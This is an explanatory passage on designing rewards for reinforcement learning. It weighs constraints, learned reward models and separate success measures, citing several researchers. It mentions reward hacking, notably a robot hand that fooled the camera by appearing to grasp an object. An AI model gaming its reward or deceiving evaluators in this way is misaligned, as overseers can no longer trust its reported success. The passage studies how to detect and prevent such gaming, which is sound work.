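A hard constraint can replace a weight that is difficult to choose. The designer of the driving reward can require at most one crash per million kilometres and let the algorithm adjust the penalty until the policy meets that limit, instead of calculating a penalty of 10 million points. The tunnel that Krinner and colleagues set for their racing drone was such a constraint.

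Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty to choosing the right constraints. A rule against all contact would stop the robot arm from pressing its button, while a force limit requires a number that the designer may not know. A limit on rare events is also hard to verify. The car would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below one per million kilometres. A simulator can cover that distance, but the reliability of the result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

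Designers can also train a model to predict the reward from human judgments, which avoids writing a formula for qualities that people recognise but cannot define. The predictions become unreliable when the policy behaves in ways that people never judged. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot hand that appeared to grasp an object by moving between it and the camera. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. Collecting human judgments therefore adds work, and the policy still needs testing.

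The easiest remedy is to measure success separately from the reward. This would have exposed the stopped car, the idle robot arm and the flooded grid-world rewards, as long as someone had defined success correctly. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true return alongside the shaped one. Lee adds that designers who change the reward during training, for instance by phasing out a distance bonus, should evaluate the final task throughout, or the policy may end up optimised for an intermediate objective.

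A separate measure detects a bad policy but does not repair it, and its results may come too late. Pan and colleagues note that in applications such as traffic control, the true reward may be available only occasionally or never. The measure also stops being an independent check if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until the measure looks good. Testing the finished reward with a different algorithm, a larger network and a longer training run would guard against this, but would require several more training runs.
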